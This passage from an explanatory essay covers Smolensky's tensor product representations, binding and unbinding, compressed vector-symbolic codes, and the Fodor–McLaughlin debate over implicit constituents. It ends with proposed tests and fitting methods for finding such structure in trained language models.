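A network with this code has four units, one per entry. None of them is a slot for the agent, because both roles contribute to both columns. The first row comes only from John and the second only from Mary, because the example gives each name a local code. With the distributed codes John = (1, 1) and Mary = (1, −1), "John loves Mary" becomes (2, 0; 0, 2) and "Mary loves John" becomes (2, 0; 0, −2). Every entry is now the sum of a contribution from John and one from Mary, so no single entry represents John or Mary alone.

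If the roles have local codes, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), each column becomes a slot. NETtalk's input layer is a tensor product representation (TPR) of this kind, with local codes for both the letters and the seven positions. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier connectionist codes for structures were special cases of the TPR.

They also differed in how they divided the structure into roles. Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense defined each sound's role by its neighbours instead of its numbered position, so the vowel of "weed" had the role "between w and d". This suits a task where the rules depend on neighbouring sounds. The choice of roles also affects which structures a network can distinguish. If a network has to represent the pairs "ab" and "cd" together, numbered positions give the same sum as for "ad" and "cb", whereas roles such as "before b" give different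 sums. But "between" roles can't distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa", because Smolensky's sum includes each combination of filler and role only once.

### Recovering the parts

Getting a filler back out of T is called unbinding. For each role, it uses a dual vector u, chosen so that its dot product with that role's vector is 1 and its dot product with every other role's vector is 0. Multiplying T by the dual vector for role i removes everything except the filler of that role:

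T uᵢ = Σ fₖ (rₖ · uᵢ) = fᵢ.

In the first example, the dual vector for the agent is (½, ½), since (½, ½) · (1, 1) = 1 and (½, ½) · (1, −1) = 0. Taking the dot product of each row of (1, 1; 1, −1) with this vector gives (1, 0), which is John. Doing the same with (1, −1; 1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is Mary.

Smolensky proved that this recovery is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Twenty roles therefore need role vectors of at least 20 numbers each. The filler vectors don't have to be independent.

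Unbinding also works in reverse. Multiplying T by the vector for John gives his role, or the sum of both roles if the sentence is "John loves John". Smolensky's main dispute with Fodor and McLaughlin became whether a part is a real constituent if someone can compute it from T but can't point to it in T.

A network can also operate on the whole structure without unbinding anything. Changing the sign of the second column of T turns the agent vector (1, 1) into the patient vector (1, −1) and vice versa. T changes from (1, 1; 1, −1) to (1, −1; 1, 1), so "John loves Mary" becomes "Mary loves John". The same operation swaps the roles of any other pair of names, whatever their vectors. Smolensky proved that similar linear operations can remove the first item of a string, extract either branch of a tree, or join two trees into one.

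The construction also gives an exact way to change one part. Replacing John with Mary as the agent means adding (Mary − John) ⊗ agent, which is (−1, −1; 1, 1). The total is (0, 0; 2, 0), the code for "Mary loves Mary". If a trained network used such a code, making this change inside it should change its behaviour accordingly.

However, binding words to roles doesn't bind the words to each other. Consider the two-letter strings "ax", "by", "bx" and "ay", where the roles are first and second position. The codes for "ax" and "by" have the same sum as those for "bx" and "ay", because both pairs put a and b first and x and y second. A single threshold unit therefore can't switch on for "ax" and "by" and stay off for "bx" and "ay", just as no such unit could solve the earlier problem with the dots. A unit can detect that John is the agent or that Mary is the patient, but responding only to certain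 pairs of agent and patient may require another layer of units. Smolensky acknowledged that networks would often need extra units for such combinations.

### What happens when roles overlap

Computing a dual vector requires information about all the other roles. A simpler method is to unbind with the role's own vector, but this works perfectly only if the role vectors are at right angles to one another.

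Suppose agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0.6, 0.8), while John and Mary keep their original codes. "John loves Mary" is then (1, 0; 0.6, 0.8). Unbinding with the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), or John + 0.6 · Mary. The error of 0.6 is the dot product of the two role vectors divided by the squared length of the agent vector, which is 1 here. The dual vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the patient vector, so unbinding with it removes the error and gives exactly (1, 0), the code for John.

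If the activations are noisy, the dual vector can amplify the noise by a quarter, because it is 1.25 units long. If the roles overlapped by 0.99 instead of 0.6, it would be about 7 units long and could amplify the noise sevenfold. Linear independence guarantees exact recovery only without noise, so roles that are nearly the same are of little use in practice.

Smolensky also worked out what happens when a network has more roles than dimensions, which makes exact recovery impossible. For random role vectors of length 1 in N dimensions, the expected size of the overlap between two roles is about √(2/(π(N − 1))). With 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.025, so a structure can have about 40 bindings before the expected sizes of the errors add up to the size of the correct answer. Smolensky called this a very conservative estimate, because positive and negative errors partly cancel out. A network with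 40 slots has no room for a forty-first item, but a TPR can always take another binding with a slight loss of accuracy, which he called graceful saturation.

### Clauses within clauses

Fodor and Pylyshyn's two-clause example, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", is also a problem for a simple sum of bindings, because unbinding the agent returns John + Bill.

Smolensky's answer is to apply the product again. The code for each clause becomes the filler of a larger role, such as first clause or second clause. John's contribution is then John ⊗ agent ⊗ first, and Bill's is Bill ⊗ agent ⊗ second. Unbinding "first" returns the code for "John loves Mary", and unbinding "agent" from that returns John. The network can compute a vector for the role "agent of the first clause" from the vectors for "agent" and "first", so it doesn't need to learn one separately.

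But each level of nesting multiplies the number of units. If each filler vector has F numbers and each role vector has R, a structure with d levels needs F × Rᵈ units. With F = 100 and R = 10, one level needs 1,000 units, two need 10,000 and three need 100,000. Smolensky described the growth as "potentially prohibitive".

For comparison, a vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. If each word's code were that long, binding words to 20 independent positions would require 81,920 numbers. A single vector in such a model could contain a complete TPR only if the codes for words and roles were much smaller; otherwise, it could contain only a compressed version.

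### Compressed codes

In the 1990s, Tony Plate introduced holographic reduced representations, which bind two vectors of n numbers into a third vector of the same length. They do this through an operation called circular convolution. For n = 3, it gives

c₀ = f₀r₀ + f₁r₂ + f₂r₁

c₁ = f₀r₁ + f₁r₀ + f₂r₂

c₂ = f₀r₂ + f₁r₁ + f₂r₀.

The nine products on the right are the nine entries of f ⊗ r, summed in groups of three. Plate's code is therefore a TPR followed by a fixed linear compression. The result has the same length as the original vectors, so a clause can be the filler of another clause without the vector growing.

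Vector symbolic architectures are a family of such schemes, with different binding operations. *Vector-Derived Transformation Binding*, for example, compares two of these operations by how well they encode lists and stacks and how they scale up in networks of neurons. The link to Smolensky's construction holds whenever the operation is linear in each of its two inputs. Such an operation can always be written as M(f ⊗ r), where M is a fixed matrix, and so the code for the whole structure is

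Σ M(f ⊗ r) = M Σ f ⊗ r = MT.

Some architectures also apply a threshold to the sum, and their final codes are then not linear transformations of a TPR.

Compression usually makes recovery approximate. A simple scheme with vectors of 1s and −1s binds by multiplying matching entries. Let John = (1, 1, 1, −1), Mary = (1, −1, 1, 1), agent = (1, 1, −1, −1) and patient = (1, −1, 1, −1). "John loves Mary" becomes

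(1, 1, −1, 1) + (1, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 2, 0, 0),

which has 4 numbers, compared with 16 for the full tensor product. Multiplying by the agent vector again gives (2, 2, 0, 0). This isn't the vector for John, but its dot product with John is 4 and with Mary 0, so a network that compares the result with its known vocabulary would choose John. It could still make a mistake. If Bill were (1, 1, −1, 1), he would match just as well as John. Longer random vectors make such ties unlikely, but the network then needs this extra step of comparing results with known words.

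TPRs are harder to test for because they may be compressed. If the full product doesn't fit into a model's vectors, a researcher can propose that the vectors contain a compressed version, but must then find the compression as well as the fillers and roles.

### Does a word's code depend on its role?

Multiplication can remove the similarity between codes for the same word in different roles. In the first example, John as agent is (1, 1; 0, 0) and John as patient is (1, −1; 0, 0). The dot product of these codes is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are no more alike than the codes of two unrelated words. Martin and Doumas (2019) argue in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* that this makes tensor products unsuitable as a model of human thought, which needs roles and fillers to remain independent.

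Their example is "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin". Both things are fuzzy, which should make them more similar. For any two bindings, however, the dot product is

(f₁ ⊗ r₁) · (f₂ ⊗ r₂) = (f₁ · f₂)(r₁ · r₂).

If "cactus" and "penguin" have nothing in common, f₁ · f₂ is 0, so the codes for the two phrases also have a similarity of 0, despite sharing "fuzzy". Martin and Doumas confirmed this in a simulation. In two behavioural experiments, they found that people judged things that shared a role to be similar, even if they considered those things dissimilar in isolation.

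If the vectors for "cactus", "penguin" and "fuzzy" have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, adding them instead of multiplying them would give the two phrases a cosine similarity of 0.5. But addition alone can't record which property belongs to which thing when there are several of each, so an additive code needs another way to keep track, such as activating each pair at a different time.

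Smolensky's unbinding theorem provides a partial reply. If the roles are independent, unbinding John from the agent role gives exactly the same vector as unbinding him from the patient role, so any later operation treats him the same way. Similarly, unbinding "cactus" from one phrase and "penguin" from the other gives "fuzzy" both times. The filler is independent of its role in that a network can always separate the two, even though the combined code differs by role. The reply is weaker for compressed codes, where unbinding is only approximate.

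It also doesn't explain the similarity judgements. Sharing a role never makes two tensor products more similar than their fillers are. To explain the judgements, a defender would have to assume that people compare the separate parts, or that the brain keeps a copy of the role vector alongside the product. Such a copy would raise the similarity of the two phrases to 0.5, the same as with addition. Either assumption could be true, but neither follows from the theory. The experiments are good evidence that people don't judge similarity by comparing tensor products directly, but much weaker evidence that no neural system could think with tensor products. A language model also needn't represent words as people do.

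The dependence on role also affects learning. If a unit reads T directly and the role vectors are at right angles, what it learns about John as agent doesn't carry over to John as patient. If the roles overlap by 0.6, about 60 per cent of what it learns carries over, but recovering the fillers exactly then requires dual vectors. The million-vector method for words and positions had the same problem, and tensor products solve it only if the roles overlap or if the network learns from the recovered fillers.

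### A transformer built by hand

A transformer has no units dedicated to computing tensor products, which raises the question of whether it can process structures like these. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a modified transformer that can, without training it. They wrote a symbolic program and a pair of compilers that translate it into the transformer's weights, so they know what every connection does.

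The program completes patterns. A prompt gives one example, such as "x => y" becoming "y or not x", followed by a new input, such as "(u and v) => z", for which the correct output is "z or not (u and v)". The task also includes meaningless patterns of random symbols, because a trained model might complete a familiar pattern from memory. For example, if a prompt shows that "thrice x" becomes "x x", the right answer for "thrice a" is "a a".

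The network stores a set of variables in each token's vector, including the token's symbol, its position and the part of the pattern it belongs to. The variables are roles and their values are fillers. In the software, both have local codes, so each variable has its own block of units. The simulator's default is 41 blocks of 96 units, or 3,936 numbers per token.

The program consists of 29 rules, called productions, each with a condition and an action. One early rule finds the token immediately before the current one and copies its symbol into a variable for the previous symbol. Each rule becomes one layer of the network and uses the standard components of transformer attention: a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on. The query and key implement the condition. If a condition specifies two variables, a key that matches the query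 on both has a dot product of 2 with it, and a key that matches on only one has a dot product of 1. The network divides the dot product by 2 and counts only a result of exactly 1 as a match. It then uses the value vector of the matching token, normally the leftmost if there are several, to overwrite variables in the current token.

In the appendices to the journal version, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) proved that the design also works with fully distributed TPRs, not just local codes, as long as the role vectors are at right angles to each other and all vectors have length 1. Each variable then contributes the cosine of the angle between its values in the query and the key. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the average is 1 only if every variable matches. The network would run the same program, but each unit would help encode many variables, so researchers who examined one unit at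 a time could easily miss the program.

In the 2024 preprint, the network was correct on all of the first 1,000 examples from each of four test sets. One was ordinary, and the other three contained unfamiliar words, longer parts or more parts than the examples used to train learned models. The networks that Smolensky and colleagues trained from scratch on the same task struggled with these three. The program can't yet handle a pattern that uses the same symbol for different purposes, so one prompt about dividing one fraction by another needed several kinds of bracket and division sign.

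They also proved that the programming language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a Turing machine can perform. Five layers, applied repeatedly, are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine whose program is in the prompt. This result, like the test scores, is for a modified transformer that has no MLPs and whose attention selects exactly one position. It can repeat a block of layers until nothing changes, and when generating text it passes a token's entire final vector on to the next token.

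Smolensky's theorems prove that a network can keep fillers and roles distinct in a fully distributed code and operate on the whole structure at once. The hand-built network proves that something close to a transformer can run a symbolic program. Neither result shows how likely training is to produce such a network. Smolensky and colleagues state that their work is about "computability, and not learnability", and Smolensky (2019) had made the same distinction in lecture slides about his earlier results.

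The networks trained from scratch show why the distinction matters, but they are not a clean test of learning. They were small and lacked some of the hand-built network's special features, so their failures could come from their architecture as well as their training. Smolensky pointed out in 1990 that training could find good role vectors for a network that already multiplies fillers by roles. It is harder to know whether an ordinary network will learn to do this multiplication by itself. Finding out requires fitting the equation for T to the vectors of networks that were not designed to satisfy it.

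## Implementation or explanation: the dispute over implicit parts

Even a perfect fit between T and a trained network would not have satisfied Fodor and McLaughlin. One can compute the vector for John from the code for "John loves Mary" by using the right dual vector, but the vector for John does not occur anywhere in that code. Fodor and McLaughlin held that a part must be present in the code to explain what a network does, and Smolensky disagreed. The written debate ran from 1987 to 2006, and the resulting positions lead to different expectations about what is inside a language model.

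### Coffee in a cup

Smolensky published his first reply in 1987, before Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique appeared. He asked readers to subtract a network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup with coffee and examine what remained. In the simplified version below, each unit stands for one small feature, and a second subtraction starts from a can of ground coffee.

| Feature | Cup with coffee minus empty cup | Can of coffee minus empty can |
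|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 1 |
| Hot brown liquid | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 |
| Brown granules | 0 | 1 |
| Granules touching metal | 0 | 1 |

Both remainders represent coffee, but they share only one of their three active features, so their cosine similarity is 1/3. Smolensky concluded that such a network has a family of similar vectors for coffee rather than a single one, and that the symbol "coffee" approximately describes the family.

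Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections to features apply almost unchanged to the coffee example. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" describes the coffee in a cup, and "has a handle" describes the cup, but neither is obviously a part of a thought. Someone who knows that the coffee in the can came from Brazil, and then brews some, can also infer that the coffee in the cup came from Brazil. A feature such as a burnt smell gives little basis for that inference. The example also stops too early to settle anything, because it contains no later operation that uses the remainder. Tensor products gave Smolensky a stronger reply, since a network can recover exactly the same filler from every role.

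### Must a part be present to have effects?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin answered with a stricter definition of a constituent. One expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To "token" an expression is to produce an actual instance of it, such as a written word or a pattern of activity. Writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", but a network can produce (1, 1; 1, −1), the tensor product code for that sentence with the verb left out, without producing (1, 0), the vector for John.

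They accused Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. The title "Piano Sonata No. 14" has no movements, though it refers to a piece with three. In their view, a tensor product likewise represents a sentence with parts without having those parts itself. They were willing to speak of constituents "in an extended sense", but insisted that these cause nothing, because only the activations actually present can affect other units.

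They also pointed out that a vector can be split up in many ways. The four numbers for "John loves Mary" are

John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient = (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) + (0, 1) ⊗ (1, −1),

but they are equally

(1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1).

Different sets of fillers and roles can produce the same tensor product sum. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replied that "Jack loves Jill" can also be split into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine avoids this split because its mechanism treats spaces as boundaries, and a tensor product network avoids the wrong split because its wiring multiplies by particular vectors.

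The usual split has the advantage of using the same vector for John in every sentence about him. If a and b are the vectors for the lover and the loved one, the alternative fillers are a + b and a − b, so every new pair of names needs new fillers. The alternative describes each sentence correctly, but it loses the reuse of parts that was supposed to explain systematicity.

The wiring also bears on the charge that the parts cause nothing. Suppose a later unit reads the four activations through weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0. "John loves Mary" gives it ½ + ½ = 1. "Mary loves John", whose code is (1, −1; 1, 1), gives it ½ − ½ = 0. The unit responds to John as the agent, even though the network never produces the vector for John. Similarly, when a person pushes towards the north-east on a cart whose rails run north, there is only one push, but the cart responds only to its northward component because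 of the rails.

Fodor and McLaughlin came close to granting this. A reviewer for the journal *Cognition* had asked whether Smolensky could build mechanisms that respond to the components without making them explicit. They answered that this misses the point, since a connectionist has to explain why minds must be systematic, not just how they could be. That demand is fair, but it is separate from their claim about causation and does not support it. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, observes that they never argued for that claim beyond asking, in effect, how else a process could respond to structure.

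### Trees that explain without causing

In papers from 1991 and 1995, Smolensky developed a split-level architecture. In a classical machine, the symbols both carry the meaning and take part in the machine's exact procedure, whereas in his networks whole patterns carry the meaning and the exact procedure operates on the activations of single units. A description in terms of fillers, roles and sentence trees therefore specifies which function the network computes, but only a description in terms of units and weights specifies how. He called the contribution of the trees "acausal".

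The operation that swaps lover and loved one shows what he could have meant. It changes the sign of the second column of T. The new pattern arises because some connections multiply two activations by −1, and this causal account mentions no names or roles. The operation reverses the relation for every pair of names because the columns are always a + b and a − b, so changing the sign of the second gives a + b and b − a, which is the code for the reversed sentence. This second explanation is about fillers and roles, and a list of activations would not provide it.

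In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) thought Smolensky's proposal sounded like "the offer of a free lunch", because Smolensky wanted the explanatory benefits of classical trees without putting any trees in the network. The objection is right about some codes. A theorist can assign a random vector to each of 250 sentences and say that the vectors encode 250 trees. These trees explain nothing, because the last vector can't be predicted from the other 249, and no simple operation swaps the lover and the beloved in all of them. In a tensor product code, one equation fixes every vector, and the network's weights can use that equation. Explaining a given network this way still requires showing that its vectors obey the equation and that its weights use it.

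### Two ways of being compositional

The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed in 1990 that the two sides were talking about different kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, a complex expression contains tokens of its constituents, as a written sentence contains words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the complex expression from its constituents and taking it apart again.

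Gödel numbering, a method from mathematical logic, has the functional kind without the other. For example, "cats" can be 1, "chase" 2 and "dogs" 3, with these numbers used in sentence order as exponents of the first three primes. "Cats chase dogs" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "dogs chase cats" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Since every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, anyone can recover the words in order by factoring, but no part of the numeral 2,250 stands for "cats".

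Van Gelder thought that classical theories require concatenation and that connectionists could therefore have compositional representations while rejecting the language of thought. He described the contrast as one between "two very different ways of implementing compositional structure".

But his definition also admits a network that takes every sentence apart, works on the separate words as a classical program would, and then puts the result back together. Chalmers concedes that such a network would be a classical system with an unusual storage format. A real alternative has to work on the compressed code directly, and he built his passivisation network to show that this is possible.

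### Turning active into passive without unpacking

Chalmers gave each word a local code over 13 units. His compressing network had three groups of 13 input units, 13 hidden units, and three groups of 13 output units. He trained it to reproduce its input as its output, so the 13 hidden values had to hold enough information to restore all 39 input values. When a sentence had a phrase inside it, the network compressed the phrase first and then took the resulting 13 numbers as one of its three inputs.

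The network that turned active sentences into passive ones had 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, and it made no errors on the 50 test pairs. Chalmers decoded its output by feeding it back to the compressing network. The network went from one compressed pattern to the other through two sets of connections, whereas a classical program for the same task would extract "John", "loves" and "Michael" and rebuild the sentence around them.

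The result counts strongly against the view that a process can respond to structure only if the parts are explicit in its input. It is weaker evidence that the network never separated the parts, because perfect accuracy doesn't show what the 13 hidden units computed. They could have represented the two names more or less separately. To find out, someone would have to change the hidden activations and see which words changed in the output.

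The test was also narrow. Chalmers used five fillers for each slot, and acknowledged that the model was not a theory of learning, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form passives. When he trained the compressing network on a random sample of the sentences instead of all 250, its generalisation was limited. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to his word codes and reports that different codes raised generalisation to 100 per cent. This supports the architecture, but it also shows how much of the systematicity came from a choice the experimenter made before training.

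The dispute was still unresolved in 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* noted that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that a connectionist model explained systematicity without being classical.

### Does implicit structure count as a language of thought?

Aydede thought that both sides had misunderstood what the language of thought hypothesis requires. He argued that a network has a language of thought if it meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions for a classical architecture, however it stores the parts. Whether the parts are explicit is a lower-level detail, and defenders of the hypothesis had always presented it as a claim about the cognitive level.

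He supports this by asking what makes something a notation for logic. In the abstract, a system of logic has an operation C that forms a conjunction C(x, y) from any two sentences x and y. Different inputs must give different results, and an effective procedure must recover x, y and the operation from the result. These conditions don't require writing symbols in a row. The string "(A & B)" meets them because its parts can be read from its spelling, but so does the sum A ⊗ left + B ⊗ right + "&" ⊗ middle, since unbinding recovers its parts as long as the role vectors are independent.

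Aydede also requires that every token belong to exactly one type, and that a reader can reliably determine which. Compressed codes can fail these requirements. If two names match a compressed pattern equally well, the pattern doesn't determine which name it contains, and it has no definite syntax at that point.

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, reaches a similar verdict from the opposite direction. He requires a complex symbol to have other symbols as literal parts, in space or in time, and argues that the coffee example and the tensor product schemes contain such parts. He also separates the question of whether a model implements some language of thought from whether it implements a familiar one, such as a particular rule-based program. Fodor's thesis depends only on the first question, so a network with a completely new kind of symbol could still prove him right.

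Guarini disagrees because he defines implementation strictly. For him, a lower level implements a higher one only if the higher-level account of how the system changes is complete, precise and algorithmic. Machine code implements a Fortran program in this sense, because the program alone determines every step it describes. The operations that take a tensor product apart don't correspond step by step to those that take a sentence apart, so Guarini concludes that the network is not an implementation, although it handles structure.

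Aydede avoids the word "implementation" for much the same reason, and Aydede's and Guarini's views are more compatible than they look. A network could have structured representations, and operations that depend on that structure, even if no classical program described its steps exactly. It would then have a language of thought by Aydede's standard but would not implement a classical program by Guarini's. Aydede's conditions are the important ones for explaining a language model by its parts, while Guarini's affect only how complete the explanation will be. Chater and Oaksford (1990) had already noted in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that structured representations could not be the main point of disagreement, because so many connectionists were working on them.

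### A common cause

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for structure that doesn't involve looking for explicit parts. He built on Evans's two speakers, one who knows 20 meanings and one who has memorised 100 sentences. Davies called a system causally systematic if the steps from input to output that follow one pattern also have one cause. In the speaker who knows the meanings, a single state helps the speaker understand all 10 sentences that contain a given name, so damage to that state affects all 10. In the speaker who memorised the sentences, damage to one state affects only one sentence.

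A tensor product network can pass this test with its parts entirely implicit. It uses the same weights to recover every agent from T, so damaging them disrupts the answer to "who loves?" for every name. A network that stored 250 random vectors would fail. The test is therefore more useful than Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, which covers the format of the code but not how the network uses it.

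Davies himself doubted that networks would pass. His 1991 paper *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues that our ordinary conception of ourselves as thinkers leads to a language of thought, and that connectionism is opposed to one. If both claims are right and the mind is a connectionist network, we have reason to doubt the ordinary conception.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies Davies's account of tacit knowledge to current models and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Davies placed tacit knowledge of a rule between having the rule written down and merely behaving in accordance with it. Budding's example of mere conformity is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well. To have tacit knowledge, a system must satisfy three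 constraints, which Budding lists as semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity.

Budding's evidence comes from an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then gave consistent answers to related questions, such as that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. Since one edit changed several answers, they probably had a common cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it concerns only one fact that the model expresses in many ways. A compositional explanation also needs evidence that "the Eiffel Tower" and "is in" make separate contributions, and that each would make the same contribution in a sentence about something else.

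### Three positions

Eliminativists hold that symbolic descriptions of a network are false and that the network contains no such symbols. One argument is that a network may store many beliefs in the same weights, so no belief corresponds to a separate state. Eliminativists can accept "the model represents John as the agent" as a convenient description, but they expect the real explanation to use other terms.

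Implementationalism, the second horn of the original dilemma, holds that a symbolic description can be exact and complete at its own level, and that units and weights are the mechanism that makes it true. On this view, a psychologist could ignore the units and weights except when explaining breakdowns and speed.

Smolensky's position, limitivism, is that networks behave like symbol systems in some limit and that the symbolic description is approximate outside it. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejects the ambition to replace symbolic theories altogether as a "naive form of eliminative reductionism". He argues that the lower-level theory should explain why symbolic accounts succeed in some cases and fail in others.

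One position need not cover a whole mind or model. Chalmers makes this point with two imaginary behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who tell the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or merely implement behaviourism. Their mistake is to suppose that conditioning is all there is to explain. Likewise, a network might implement a classical account of grammar but need a different account for perception or similarity judgements. A language model could match nested brackets by an exact rule but choose between near-synonyms in a way that no symbolic rule describes.

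Limitivism is the position that most needs defending, because it is not obvious that a description can be false and still explain something.

### How an approximate description can explain

Smolensky's main example is a network that answers questions about one simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. Units in a second set, which he called knowledge atoms, each stand for a combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow. He built these combinations into the connections by hand. To answer a question, the units adjust to one another, with randomness that gradually decreases, until they settle on an answer.

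No unit in the network contains Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. But given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably reaches the right answer, as if it were applying the circuit laws. It settles the parts of its answer in essentially the same order as a program that applies rules one after another. With too little time, however, it makes errors, and with contradictory information it satisfies as many constraints as it can, whereas a strict logical system might deduce anything. Smolensky compared the network to a quantum system that looks Newtonian under the right conditions.

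A critic can turn the comparison against him. If quantum mechanics is right, Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, which seems to favour eliminativism. But a false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about the heavens, and his epicycles don't exist, but the planets he described do. So the falsity of an exact symbolic theory doesn't settle whether its symbols are more like the epicycles or the planets.

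Newtonian mechanics has a better claim to explain than most false theories, because physicists can calculate how wrong it is. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an object of mass m whose position is definite to within Δx has a velocity that is indefinite by at least

Δv = ħ / (2mΔx),

where ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For a ball of 150 grams located to within a thousandth of a millimetre, this is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ metres per second, which nobody will ever notice. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, it is about 580 kilometres per second, and the idea of a definite path is useless. The same formula accounts for the success with the ball and the failure with the electron.

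Something similar happens in tensor products with overlapping roles. If the role vectors have length 1 and an overlap of c, reading out the agent of "John loves Mary" with its own role vector gives John + c × Mary. The network behaves almost exactly like a symbol system when c is 0.01, but when c is 0.6, noise will often tip the result towards the wrong name. The formula also predicts that the network will confuse John with Mary, who is in the sentence, more often than with Bill, who isn't. An exact symbolic theory gives no reason to expect this pattern, and it wouldn't be obvious from the weights alone.

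The units themselves are another source of inexactness. Smolensky notes that in a purely linear network, the description in terms of patterns obeys the same kind of law as the description in terms of units. If the input is a sum of patterns p₁ + p₂ and the weights form a matrix W, the output is Wp₁ + Wp₂, so each pattern contributes independently of the other. If the units have thresholds, the contributions are no longer independent. With a threshold of 1, two patterns that each give a unit 0.6 have no effect separately but switch it on together. Nearly all useful networks have thresholds or similar nonlinearities, so their parts will interact to some extent.

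The comparison with physics is weakest for trained networks. Smolensky knew in which limit his circuit model would obey Ohm's law because he had designed it, and the overlap c is known only for a code that somebody has specified. Nobody has derived from a language model's training how closely it should approximate a symbol system. The symbolic approximation may also not be accurate for ordinary sentences, as classical mechanics is for the ball but not for the electron. For language models, then, limitivism provides the form of an explanation, and researchers have to measure how large the errors are and when they occur.

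### Five tests for a trained network

The philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued, in a talk at the Australian National University, that recent evidence from deep learning shows that the original dilemma is a false dichotomy. Whether it does depends on what each position predicts. Fodor, Smolensky and the others were arguing about human minds and small networks and did not discuss today's language models, so the predictions below are reconstructions. A defender of any of the positions might dispute some of them.

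Suppose a researcher finds that a model represents "John loves Mary" as h = (1.1, 0.9; 1, −0.8) and proposes that this is the tensor product (1, 1; 1, −1) plus a leftover of (0.1, −0.1; 0, 0.2).

The readout test is whether one fixed rule can recover the parts from every sentence. The dual vector for the agent, (½, ½), gives (1.0, 0.1), which is close to John's vector. Implementationalists expect such a rule to work apart from noise, and limitivists expect its errors to follow a pattern. Eliminativists may not count a success against their view, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

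In the editing test, the researcher replaces one part and checks whether the model behaves as if only that part of the input had changed. Adding (Mary − John) ⊗ agent to h gives (0.1, −0.1; 2, 0.2), and the model should continue as it would after "Mary loves Mary". This test challenges eliminativism the most, because if the parts are only a convenient way of speaking, there is no reason for an edit that follows the equation to work better than any other change of the same size.

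The test of new pairings repeats both procedures on combinations that the researcher excluded from the data used to find the rule and, ideally, from the model's training. A lookup table can pass the first two tests on familiar sentences, but it has no entry for a name that appears as an agent for the first time.

For the stability test, the researcher reads out the code for John from different sentences and roles, then compares the recovered vectors. The readout has to come first because a tensor product can make the raw codes for one word in two roles completely dissimilar. Implementationalists should expect the recovered vectors to be the same, while Smolensky's coffee example suggests they will be only similar.

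In the last test, the researcher subtracts the leftover (0.1, −0.1; 0, 0.2) from h, so that only the tensor product remains, and runs the rest of the model. The leftover can matter even if it is small. For example, a later unit that switches on when the fourth number is above −0.9 will be on for h and off for the tensor product alone.

| Test | Implementationalism | Limitivism | Eliminativism |
|---|---|---|---|
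| Can one fixed rule read out the parts? | Yes, apart from noise | Nearly, with patterned errors | Possibly, but the model need not use them |
| Does editing one part act like changing that part of the input? | Yes | Mostly, with some side effects | No, or only case by case |
| Does the rule hold for unseen pairings? | Yes | Usually, less well for unusual ones | Only for those close to familiar ones |
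| Does a part keep its code across contexts? | Yes, after readout | Roughly | No |
| Does the leftover affect behaviour? | Only as a hardware fault would | Yes, under conditions the theory should specify | Yes, throughout |

Implementationalism and limitivism disagree most about the leftover, the part of a representation that the symbolic description omits. If removing it doesn't change how a model behaves, the symbolic description has captured everything that matters to the behaviour tested. If removing it does change the behaviour, implementationalists can still blame the hardware, as they did for human errors on deeply nested sentences. That defence is harder to maintain if the leftover carries meaning of its own, for example if removing it changes which sense of an ambiguous word the model chooses.

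Limitivism has the opposite weakness, because almost any result between perfect success and complete failure would fit "approximately symbolic". A limitivist therefore has to say beforehand what the approximation depends on. They can get this from the equation with overlapping roles, which implies that errors should grow with the number of bindings in a vector, that the model should mix up words from the same sentence more often than it brings in words from outside, and that its behaviour should go wrong on the sentences with a large readout error.

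## Fitting tensor-product equations to trained networks

Each of those five tests starts from an equation for a network's vectors, but nobody can read such an equation directly from the weights. The DISCOVER method ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations") finds one by fitting. A researcher proposes fillers and roles, trains a tensor-product equation to match the network's vectors, and then replaces the real vectors with the equation's output to see whether the network still gives the right answers. It usually does, both in small networks that reverse lists of letters and in a language model with billions of weights. This success is hard to interpret because an equation of this form can fit perfectly even if the network has a separate, unrelated vector for every word in every position.

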